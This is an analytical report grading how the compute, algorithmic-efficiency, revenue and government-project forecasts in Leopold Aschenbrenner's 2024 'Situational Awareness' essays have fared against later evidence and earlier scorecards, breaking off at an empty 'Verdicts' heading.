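# How the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 "Situational Awareness" essays have fared

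## What the essays predicted and how the predictions can be graded

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It was published on 4 June 2024. By August, critics such as Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, were arguing that its assumptions needed closer scrutiny. Aschenbrenner gave years and quantities for many of his predictions, such as the number of chips in a training cluster, gigawatts of power, dollars of revenue and the start of a government project. Two and a half years later, some of those dates have passed and others fall at the end of this month.

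Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document and that OpenAI treated this as leaking sensitive information. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), drawing on Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, adds that he had also sent the board a memo about security. Alongside the essays, he launched an investment fund based on the same thesis.

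### The argument, link by link

Aschenbrenner measures progress in powers of ten. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten; half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, which he rounds to three. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in what he calls effective compute, and on a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes a sum:

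OOMs of effective compute = log₁₀(gain in training compute) + log₁₀(gain in algorithmic efficiency)

A laboratory that trains with 100 times the compute, using methods ten times as efficient, has gained 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs.

In chapter I, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he puts the trends in compute and algorithms at about half an OOM a year each. By his count, the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) took 4.5 to 6 OOMs and carried models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, and so a second jump of similar size. That best guess is about one OOM higher than the two trends imply, since together they would add four OOMs in four years. His best guess for algorithms is two OOMs, so the total requires three from compute, which he calls only "plausible", while he considers two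 "very likely".

More effective compute makes a model smarter, but Aschenbrenner relies on "unhobbling" to make it work like a colleague. This is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step before answering, using tools, and remembering what it learned last week. He thinks these changes will turn a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee and works alone for weeks. He leaves unhobbling out of the OOM count because he sees no good way to put it on the same scale.

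He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean the combination of the two. He complains that others have watered the term down to "a really good chatbot". His stricter definition requires a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, with nearly all other remote jobs to follow soon after. A system could meet this definition even if robotics came later or regulation slowed the use of AI in medicine or law.

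AI research matters most to him because automating it would speed up further AI progress. In chapter II, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He accepts that the limited supply of chips for experiments would be their most important bottleneck. But he guesses that they would use those chips at least ten times as effectively as people do, and that this would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five or more orders of magnitude, into a year. He calls this the "intelligence explosion" and says it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans.

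Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would decide wars, so any rival state would want to steal it, and could do so by copying the model weights, the file of numbers that make up a trained model. In chapter IV, *The Project*, he writes that a private company probably cannot protect that file against the full force of Chinese espionage. He also thinks no government would leave such a weapon with a start-up's chief executive. He therefore predicts that the US government will step in and that the leading laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort he calls The Project.

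Dubach compares this to a series circuit, in which one dead component stops the current. The comparison fits failures better than successes: if compute stops growing, the case for a government project in 2027 fails too, but a gigawatt data center that opens on time is evidence about money and electricity and little evidence about whether agents can do research. The number of links also matters. If each of six had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would come true only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Aschenbrenner seems to know this. In a passage of the interview that Dubach quotes, he says he is often "trying to tell the modal story", meaning the single most likely path, which can still be improbable.

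### What he dated, and how firmly

The table lists the main dated claims. Most of the numbers come from chapter IIIa, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A training cluster is a set of connected AI chips that can train one model together. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The claim about college graduates is in the introduction. *Retrospective Book Review* quotes that introduction and is the write-up of a reading group that read the essays in the summer of 2025.

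| Due | Claim | Hedge used | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI systems outpace many college graduates | none ("will") | Introduction |
| "2025/2026 or so" | AI brings big tech companies $100 billion or more a year; models beat PhDs at raw problem-solving | "I expect" | Chapter IV |
| Mid-2026 | One big tech company reaches a $100 billion run rate from AI | "very naively extrapolating" | Chapter IIIa |
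| ~2026 | Largest training cluster: about 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW, tens of billions of dollars | "rough back-of-the-envelope" | Chapter IIIa |
| ~2026 | World AI investment of about $500 billion a year; AI uses 5% of US electricity | "best guess" (for yearly doubling) | Chapter IIIa |
| 2027 | World AI investment above $1 trillion a year | "could be" | Chapter IIIa |
| End of 2027 | Effective compute 3–6 OOMs above GPT-4 | "best guess of ~5" | Chapter I |
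| 2027 | AGI | "strikingly plausible"; "we are on course" | Chapter I |
| 2027/28 | Agents start to automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely | none ("will") | Chapter IV |
| 2027/28 | "Some form of" US government AGI project | none ("we'll get") | Chapter IV |
| ~2028 | Largest cluster: about 10 million H100-equivalents, 10 GW, hundreds of billions of dollars | "on the path to" | Chapter IIIa |
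| 2028/29 | Intelligence explosion under way | none ("will") | Chapter IV |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence | none ("will") | Chapter IV |
| ~2030 | Largest cluster: about 100 million H100-equivalents, 100 GW, over 20% of US electricity, $1 trillion or more | "headed to" | Chapter IIIa |

Aschenbrenner hedges more about chips and spending, where he has a trendline to extend, than about the government and superintelligence, where he relies on an analogy with the Manhattan Project and the spring of 2020. The weaker evidence should have made him more cautious. The lack of hedging is partly a matter of tone, since Chapter IV is a story and would be unreadable with a caveat in every sentence. But a reader who takes the wording literally will conclude that he was surer of The Project than of the size of a data center.

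AGI by 2027 is the hardest prediction to grade, because Aschenbrenner changes both how strongly he states it and what he means by AGI within a single chapter. He opens Chapter I by calling it "strikingly plausible", and near the end writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027". In the next paragraph he concedes that the error bars are large and that progress could stall for lack of training data, a possibility he earlier gives "a very real chance". In an addendum he argues that the most likely year for AGI falls "later this decade or so", and that if the present build-up does not produce it within five to ten years, it may be a long way off. He also describes AGI in one place as doing an AI engineer's work and in another as able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs".

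Chapter II gives another timetable as the slower case. In 2026/27, a "proto-automated-engineer" with blind spots speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times; in 2027/28, systems that automate more than 90% of research triple the pace; and in 2028/29, full automation brings a tenfold pace. On this schedule, AGI could fail to arrive by the end of 2027 and Aschenbrenner would still be roughly right about what follows.

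Anyone who wants to call Aschenbrenner right or wrong in January 2028 will find a sentence to quote, though none of this is dishonest and readers who reach the end will see the caveats. "Strikingly plausible" is the hardest phrase to grade because it gives no probability. Even a 30% chance of AGI within three and a half years would have been striking in 2024, and AGI failing to arrive would hardly refute that estimate. A missed date would, however, count against "on course." The fairest test is whether AGI in his strict sense arrives by 31 December 2027, with the hedge reported next to the result and the slower timetable scored separately.

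Ranges need similar care, and the best guess is the figure to score. Three to six OOMs means anything from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase, and a forecast that wide is hard to get wrong. The figure Aschenbrenner repeats, and the one his readers remember, is 100,000-fold. In the chapter's closing lines he writes "100,000x+", which leaves out the lower half of the range.

### Rules for a fair grade

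This report grades a claim as vindicated if it came true as stated, contradicted if the evidence goes against it, pending if its date has not passed, and not checkable if there is not enough public evidence to judge it.

Each quantity is scored at its forecast date. A date such as "2025/26" runs to the end of 2026, "27/28" runs to the end of 2028, and "~2026" covers all of 2026. If a quantity grows exponentially, a shortfall can be converted into a delay. For example, if a cluster should grow by half an order of magnitude a year and turns out three times too small, the forecast is about a year late, which is more informative than "wrong by 67%". Grading also has to use the right starting date, because the cluster table starts from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, while the four years in chapter I start from 2023. Aschenbrenner writes that half an order of magnitude more compute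 from the trillion-dollar cluster would be well within his error bars.

Forecasts, warnings and advice need separate treatment. If the laboratories ignore Aschenbrenner's advice to tighten security, that does not make a forecast wrong. A warning that comes true shows foresight only if he said the event would happen, not merely that it would be bad. The main claim of "The Project" counts as a forecast because he twice calls it descriptive, though he also plainly thinks the government should run the Project.

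A conditional claim cannot be tested until its condition holds. For example, "A hundred million automated researchers would compress a decade of progress into a year" cannot be tested while there are no automated researchers. The government project is harder to grade. Chapter IV gives it an unconditional date, but the project depends on a shared conviction in Washington that AGI is close, which in turn depends on what the models can do. If AGI slips to 2032 and nothing resembling The Project exists in 2028, the dated forecast will have failed, but the conditional forecast that a government will take over once AGI is near will not yet have been tested.

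A claim is pending if its deadline hasn't passed, and on trend if progress is fast enough to meet that deadline, so a pending claim can be badly behind. *Retrospective Book Review* raises the related question of whether Aschenbrenner would be right if the capability jump arrived by 2027 but came entirely from unhobbling. If the claim is split into parts that are graded separately, the capability forecast would be correct, the effective compute forecast would be wrong, and the theory connecting them would be somewhat weakened.

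Revenue is a useful test of these rules because Aschenbrenner states the claim three times, each slightly differently. In chapter IIIa, a company like Google or Microsoft "plausibly" reaches a $100 billion run rate by about 2026. Later in that chapter, he extends a six-month doubling he had observed at OpenAI and gives the date as mid-2026. In chapter IV, the claim is about annual revenue, for several big tech companies, by 2025/2026 or so. The second version is the most precise. It implies a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of March 2026, three months before the end of June. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, put the best available figure at that time at $60 billion. The verdict in March was therefore pending, with revenue roughly six weeks behind the trend.

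That depends on accepting the $60 billion figure. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, calls it the most generous available and compares it with the run rates reported that spring, which were a little over $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 to $20 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's figure gives a delay of nine months. But OpenAI is not a "big tech company" as the claim uses the term, since its examples are Google, Microsoft and Meta, and those firms do not have to report AI revenue separately. A grader therefore has to decide which firms count before looking up any figure. The mid-2026 wording can be graded "pending" only until 1 July 2026, and the "~2026" wording until the end of that year.

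### Earlier scorecards

Several people have tried to grade the essays, in quite different ways. The first was Nathan Delisle, who posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025. He checked the OOM arithmetic for each driver separately and gave no tally of hits and misses. Edison summarises the result as the predicted pace being "roughly supported", with individual models falling up to half an OOM above or below the trendline. The check's narrow scope probably made it more reliable, but it tested only the early steps of the essays' argument.

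Jamie Harris published a much broader review on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 March 2026. According to Harris, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the substantive analysis using Harris's prompts and framing, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The analysis found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast, benchmark results were about where he expected, and revenue and the government's response were behind. The prediction of AGI by 2027 was unresolved. The page also gave numerical ratings, which depended on judgment. One commenter objected that missing the revenue figure by less than a factor of two, with the deadline still months off, was not that bad. Harris agreed that the rating looked harsh and changed the wording.

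In June 2026 Edison, who posts under that name on the same forum, produced the tally that is easiest to quote, with three claims on track, one wrong, two open, and two too early to grade. Edison estimates that more than 30% of the text is probably AI-generated. The tally's best feature is a list, fixed in advance, of conditions that would change each verdict. One condition is too loose. Edison will mark the prediction of AGI by 2027 wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the deadline, but Aschenbrenner's definition requires automating all of it. A system that did 40% of the work might therefore avoid a "wrong" verdict without meeting that definition.

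Dubach assessed the predictions in an essay that uses evidence up to 21 May 2026, and revised it that August. He found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, gained support or were on track, while most of the "political prescriptions" were unfulfilled or had gone into reverse. He argues that extrapolating trends works for processes that follow regular curves and fails where elections and coalitions decide the outcome. That is plausible, but the contrast partly reflects how he sorted the material. He credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that American chips would go to the Gulf states, though the essays mostly warn against building there, and with a forecast of a $400 billion chip market that AMD made. His "political prescriptions" include a merger of the laboratories and trillions of dollars from Congress. Aschenbrenner did predict both, but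 the period he gave runs to the end of 2028, so Dubach calls the political verdict provisional.

The graders agree about the investment predictions but disagree about the government ones. Harris rates those as behind, Edison as open, and Dubach as mostly unfulfilled or reversed. I doubt any of them would dispute the others' facts.

They differ on whether a slow start counts against a prediction whose date has not yet arrived. They disagree more about open-weight models, which anyone may download. Edison marks "open source fades" as the one clear miss, but admits that this grade rests on what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, not on the narrowest wording. A commenter replied that it was a miss but not a clear one, since investors evidently still believe that proprietary models have a lead. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner was right that the technology would spread but wrong about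 how, because he expected theft and Chinese laboratories instead relied on published papers and reverse engineering.

The scorecards are also not independent of one another. Edison's "on track" verdict for effective compute cites Delisle's audit, which was a year old by then, and the revenue discussion relies on Harris. When two scorecards agree, they may therefore be drawing on the same evidence.

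The tallies depend on which claims the grader includes and how they are divided. Edison lists eight claims, while the AI Prophecy Index (2025), a public ledger of AI forecasts, tracks 22 from Aschenbrenner. Edison also leaves revenue and the "shocking" leap in capability out of its table, though it says both count against him. Including them as misses would have changed the tally from three on track and one wrong to three on track and three wrong. The choice of claims can just as easily favor him. The two forward tables in chapter IIIa contain 28 figures for chips, cost, power and the like between 2024 and 2030. Nearly all of them follow from two assumed growth rates, about threefold a year for the largest cluster and twofold for total investment, so a grader who scored every figure separately could report many successes when only two assumptions had proved right.

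Aschenbrenner's prediction of "The Project" can be graded as one claim or several. The wording "some form of government AGI project" is easy to satisfy. The prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is very hard to satisfy because it requires several of his own details to come true before it closes: at least 200 researchers moved to a secure location, a project primarily in the domain of national security, and a trillion dollars spent on its computing. A large defense program run through contractors could satisfy the first wording but not the second.

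## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Most of Aschenbrenner's other predictions depend on his count of orders of magnitude (OOMs), which adds 0.5 OOMs a year for training compute and 0.5 for algorithmic efficiency. He took both rates from trends others had already measured, so checking them requires examining how those people measured the trends as well as what happened next.

### Where the two rates came from

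For compute, he used estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. In chapter I of *Situational Awareness* he lists about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is therefore a factor of 75, or nearly 2 OOMs, and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 a factor of 27 to 133, or roughly 1.5 to 2. He puts the whole climb at 3,000 to 10,000 times, which is 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (The low end is a little generous, since 8 × 10²⁴ divided by 4 × 10²¹ is 2,000.)

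That is close to 1 OOM a year, about twice the rate he goes on to forecast. He discounted it because he thought GPT-3 was a special case, since OpenAI had jumped from a small experiment to filling an entire data center, while GPT-4 needed a new and much bigger cluster. He instead based his forecast of 0.5 OOMs a year on Epoch AI's longer record, in which the compute used to train frontier systems had grown at roughly that rate for a decade and a half. That forecast now looks cautious, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 (0.7 OOMs) a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

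The best evidence on algorithmic efficiency came from image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) compared systems built between 2012 and 2021 to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, and estimated how much less compute the later ones needed for the same accuracy. Aschenbrenner infers a rate of about 0.5 OOMs a year from their results, which means the same performance takes 100 times less compute after four years. He liked this evidence because image researchers had published most of their methods. For language models, he cites a newer Epoch AI study that found a similar rate from 2012 to 2023. He warns that its error bars are wider and that it misses recent gains because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods.

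Aschenbrenner also tried to count the gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 directly, but this derivation is much looser. Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year would make 2 OOMs. But GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of progress should count, which makes 1 OOM. As a cross-check, he noted that OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling rules, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, and the cost of running a model grows roughly with its size. If effective compute rose by N OOMs, then, the price should have risen by N/2 OOMs. Because the price stayed flat, Aschenbrenner infers that better methods supplied half of the gain in effective compute. He calls the calculation naive, and it is, because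 a company can also lower its prices by running the same model more efficiently, which does nothing for training.

Aschenbrenner put the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with 3.5 to 4 from compute and 1 to 2 from algorithms. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected another 3 to 6, with 2 to 3 from compute and 1 to 3 from algorithms. His best guess was about five, which he illustrated by saying that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 would be able to train a model of that level in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this speedup is consistent with five OOMs.

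The forecast of another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 requires the upper half of that range, and four years of the two trends fall short of it. His best guess makes more sense if the count starts in August 2022, as it does in the cluster table of chapter IIIa. The two trends would then add 5.3 OOMs over the five years and four months to the end of 2027. The starting date therefore changes the total by more than one OOM, and he never says which date he used for his best guess.

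### How far training compute has grown

Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 25 times as much, or 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

Whether 1.4 OOMs is on schedule again depends on the starting date. The trend predicts 1.46 OOMs for the 35 months from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, to July 2025, so Grok 4 came about six weeks late. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend predicts 1.17 OOMs, so Grok 4 came more than five months early. Measuring from release to release is fairer, because OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after training it. Either way, the forecast held up well for its first year.

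Little public data is available since then. On 22 September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still named Grok 4, then 14 months old, as the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing 5 times a year, someone should by then have finished a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Secrecy probably explains the gap better than a slowdown does, since Epoch AI can list only what outsiders are able to estimate, and companies kept building data centers throughout. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to guess which models are large, but the resulting estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute produced the performance.

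*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, suggests an unofficial 2026 figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, "probably" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A comment that also seems to be Nesov's, posted under *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), derives the same number. An AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing in late 2025. Suppose it put 300 megawatts into one run, enough for about 200,000 H100 chips, which together can do about 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

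This is an estimate of what Anthropic could have done with its hardware, not necessarily what it did. It also assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers that were usual when OpenAI trained GPT-4. About half of the apparent speed therefore comes from lower precision. Aschenbrenner expected labs to lower precision and counted it as a hardware gain. If the estimate is right, Mythos 5 is 1.8 OOMs above GPT-4, between the two versions of the trend.

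| Training run | FLOP | OOMs above GPT-4 | Trend from August 2022 | Trend from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (Nesov's estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| "+2", by the end of 2027 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| "+3", by the end of 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Meeting "+2", which Aschenbrenner called very likely, requires a completed training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is four times the compute used for Grok 4 and only one and a half times Nesov's figure for Mythos 5. The trend passes that point in August 2026 or March 2027, so "+2" was an easy target by his own reckoning.

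"+3" is much harder. It takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40 times Grok 4's compute and 15 times Nesov's figure for Mythos 5. The trendline from August 2022 doesn't reach that level until August 2028, so the best guess of five OOMs needs compute to run at least eight months ahead of trend, unless algorithmic progress contributes more than two. Nesov projects a run of this size for 2028, then only another factor of 11 by 2031. Aschenbrenner also thought the scale-up would slow once spending reached the limit of what companies could afford, though he put that in the early 2030s.

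A laboratory can reach these figures without a proportionally bigger cluster by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer forever, because a model that trains for years is out of date when it finishes. If they stop getting longer, growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

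### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Until 2025, each new whole-number model in OpenAI's GPT series used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had continued this pattern. GPT-5 almost certainly took far less. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

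The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers shape how it uses what it learned, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, and post-training suddenly improved performance much more. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the performance that previously required $200 million and $2 million.

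OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but post-training a large model takes more time and experiments, and it needs carefully made practice tasks that OpenAI may not have had. OpenAI was also in a hurry. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than an Anthropic model with less pre-training. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

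OpenAI was still spending heavily on compute. Epoch AI puts its spending on research computing, which includes final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

Aschenbrenner forecasts the compute "used for frontier AI systems", which could mean the largest training run or the run that produced the best model. The difference hardly mattered in 2024 but mattered a great deal by 2025. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models took less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025, took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 0.2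 OOMs above GPT-4, whereas the trend from August 2022 implied about 1.25. Models like this one were two years behind the compute forecast.

Edison's scorecard grades the scaling claim "on track" and would change that to "wrong" if the next frontier generation fell more than an order of magnitude below the trendline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already fallen that far below it in raw training compute 16 months before Edison set the condition, though it may not have in effective compute. Edison does not say which measure the condition uses.

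It is fairest to apply the prediction to the largest training run, since Aschenbrenner derived the rate from clusters and budgets and wrote of what a laboratory "will be able to" train. But the GPT-5 episode also shows a weakness in how he counts progress. If a post-training technique that uses little compute replaces nine-tenths of the pre-training, the compute term shrinks, while the technique counts as unhobbling, which he leaves out of the sum. Total effective compute then appears to fall while the model gets better, so a reader who followed only the OOM count would have concluded in August 2025 that progress had reversed.

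Epoch AI expected the shift away from larger training runs to be brief. By one estimate, developers could multiply post-training compute by 10 every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and could then grow only as fast as the total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list nearly three weeks later, and the prediction remains unconfirmed.

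Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. A laboratory may use a large model to write practice material for a small one. Epoch AI raises, but does not answer, the question of whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's. The choice can easily change the small model's figure tenfold.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Aschenbrenner's most vivid example of algorithmic progress is that the cost of running a model that gets about half the questions right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell by nearly 1,000 times in under two years. The two cautious factors behind this figure, 20 and 30, multiply to 600. He admits that training costs may not have fallen by the same amount. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task.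 Training efficiency has to be measured separately, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of 20.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), the Epoch AI work that Aschenbrenner relied on. It compares more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 on how well each model predicted the next word in standard texts. It estimates that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to an annual factor of 5.3 to 1.8.

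In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and another group of colleagues combined many tests into a single capability scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got far higher figures that same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once a large model has reached it. He found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year.

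| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in compute needed, per year | OOMs a year | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | about 3× | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Quality of the base model | about 3× | 0.5 | 2 (range 1–3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score on a combined capability scale | about 6× (1–50×) | 0.8 (0–1.7) | 3.1 (0–6.8) |
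| Scher, 2025 | A level that a larger model reached earlier | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 | 4.8–7.1 |

Most of the difference comes from what each method counts, so it is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner was too cautious. Tests of text prediction measure the base model and little else. Scores on coding or mathematics also improve when developers add reasoning, choose better data or train for tasks that resemble the test. Aschenbrenner counts some of these gains as unhobbling and deliberately leaves them out of algorithmic efficiency, so part of the 6 belongs under unhobbling. Estimates of catch-up progress include still more, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one (a practice called distillation) and these estimates don't count the large model's compute.

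The best-fitting estimate comes from the 2024 study, which measures almost exactly what Aschenbrenner means by algorithmic efficiency and matches his forecast. But he took his number from this study, and its data stop in 2023. It therefore supports the trend he started from but can't show whether the trend continued.

Individual models give a rough idea of later progress. A comment under *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* (2025) puts the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from mid-2025, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. That is a seventh of what GPT-4 took, and both models are much better than the original GPT-4. The efficiency gain is therefore at least 0.8 OOMs and presumably much larger, depending on how much of the improvement one credits to post-training and distillation.

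### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it fails. The results of the 2024 study imply that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main inventions of that period from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a factor of 10. Inventions that only other papers had measured added less than another factor of 10.

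Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest of the gain when they varied the size of the models. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which largely replaced an older type called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute. Extrapolating to large scales, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. Developers of small models had seen much slower progress than the usual figure suggests.

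The finding undermines a central step in Aschenbrenner's method, which is to add gains in compute to gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a design is 10 times as efficient as its predecessor for a small model, and 100 times as efficient for a model with 1,000 times the compute. A laboratory that moves from the small model to the large one gains 3 OOMs from compute and a fourth because the same design is more efficient at the larger scale. An economist would record that fourth OOM as algorithmic progress, although nobody had invented anything new. The two rates of 0.5 OOMs a year then partly count the same growth twice, and if compute growth slows, growth in algorithmic efficiency will slow too.

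Until that happens, the effect works in Aschenbrenner's favor, because such gains are largest for the frontier models he cares about. He gives an example in a footnote in chapter I, where he writes that the Chinchilla rules save a factor of 3 in compute at about the scale of GPT-3, and more at larger scales.

Algorithmic gains can also shrink as models grow. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each word. Nesov estimates from published experiments that a model using one parameter in 8 gets about 3 times as much out of its compute as a model that uses all of them, and one using a parameter in 30 gets about 6 times as much. However, sparser models need more text per active parameter, and he expects text to run short. He imagines a 2028 model with 15 times the raw compute of the 2026 one. Greater sparsity should double that advantage to 30 times,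 but the model would need 4.5 times as much text as it has, so he lowers the total to about 20, which removes most of the gain from sparsity.

### An order of magnitude of what?

Some early critics objected to the whole exercise of counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), because it was unclear what was growing by a factor of 10. Compute, effective compute and intelligence are different things, and the OOMs in the essays seem to shift from one to the next. Several of the charts are sketches that combine estimates of past models with a hand-drawn future and labels like "preschooler" and "smart high-schooler", but their logarithmic axes make them look like measurements.

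The operations used in training can be counted, at least by whoever runs the computers. Algorithmic efficiency is the ratio of the operations two methods need to reach the same performance. Unhobbling has no such measure, and Aschenbrenner leaves it out of his sum of compute and efficiency gains. His caption describes the main chart as rough estimates.

The answer works less well for total effective compute, because "equal performance" has to be measured on some test, and the choice of test greatly changes the result. If training compute ends 2027 at 2.5 OOMs above GPT-4, four years of algorithmic progress at the 2024 study's rate would bring effective compute to 4.4 OOMs above GPT-4, a little under Aschenbrenner's best guess. Scher's highest rate would bring it to 9.6 OOMs. A single line is a poor way to plot effective compute when two defensible measures can differ by five orders of magnitude.

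The school-age labels cannot be converted into amounts of compute, whatever the unit. Aschenbrenner does have evidence that performance on a given task improves smoothly with compute, as OpenAI showed for GPT-4 on coding problems over 6 OOMs. But that evidence cannot be used to work out how many OOMs separate a high-school student from an AI researcher. He acknowledges that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed".

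### Verdicts

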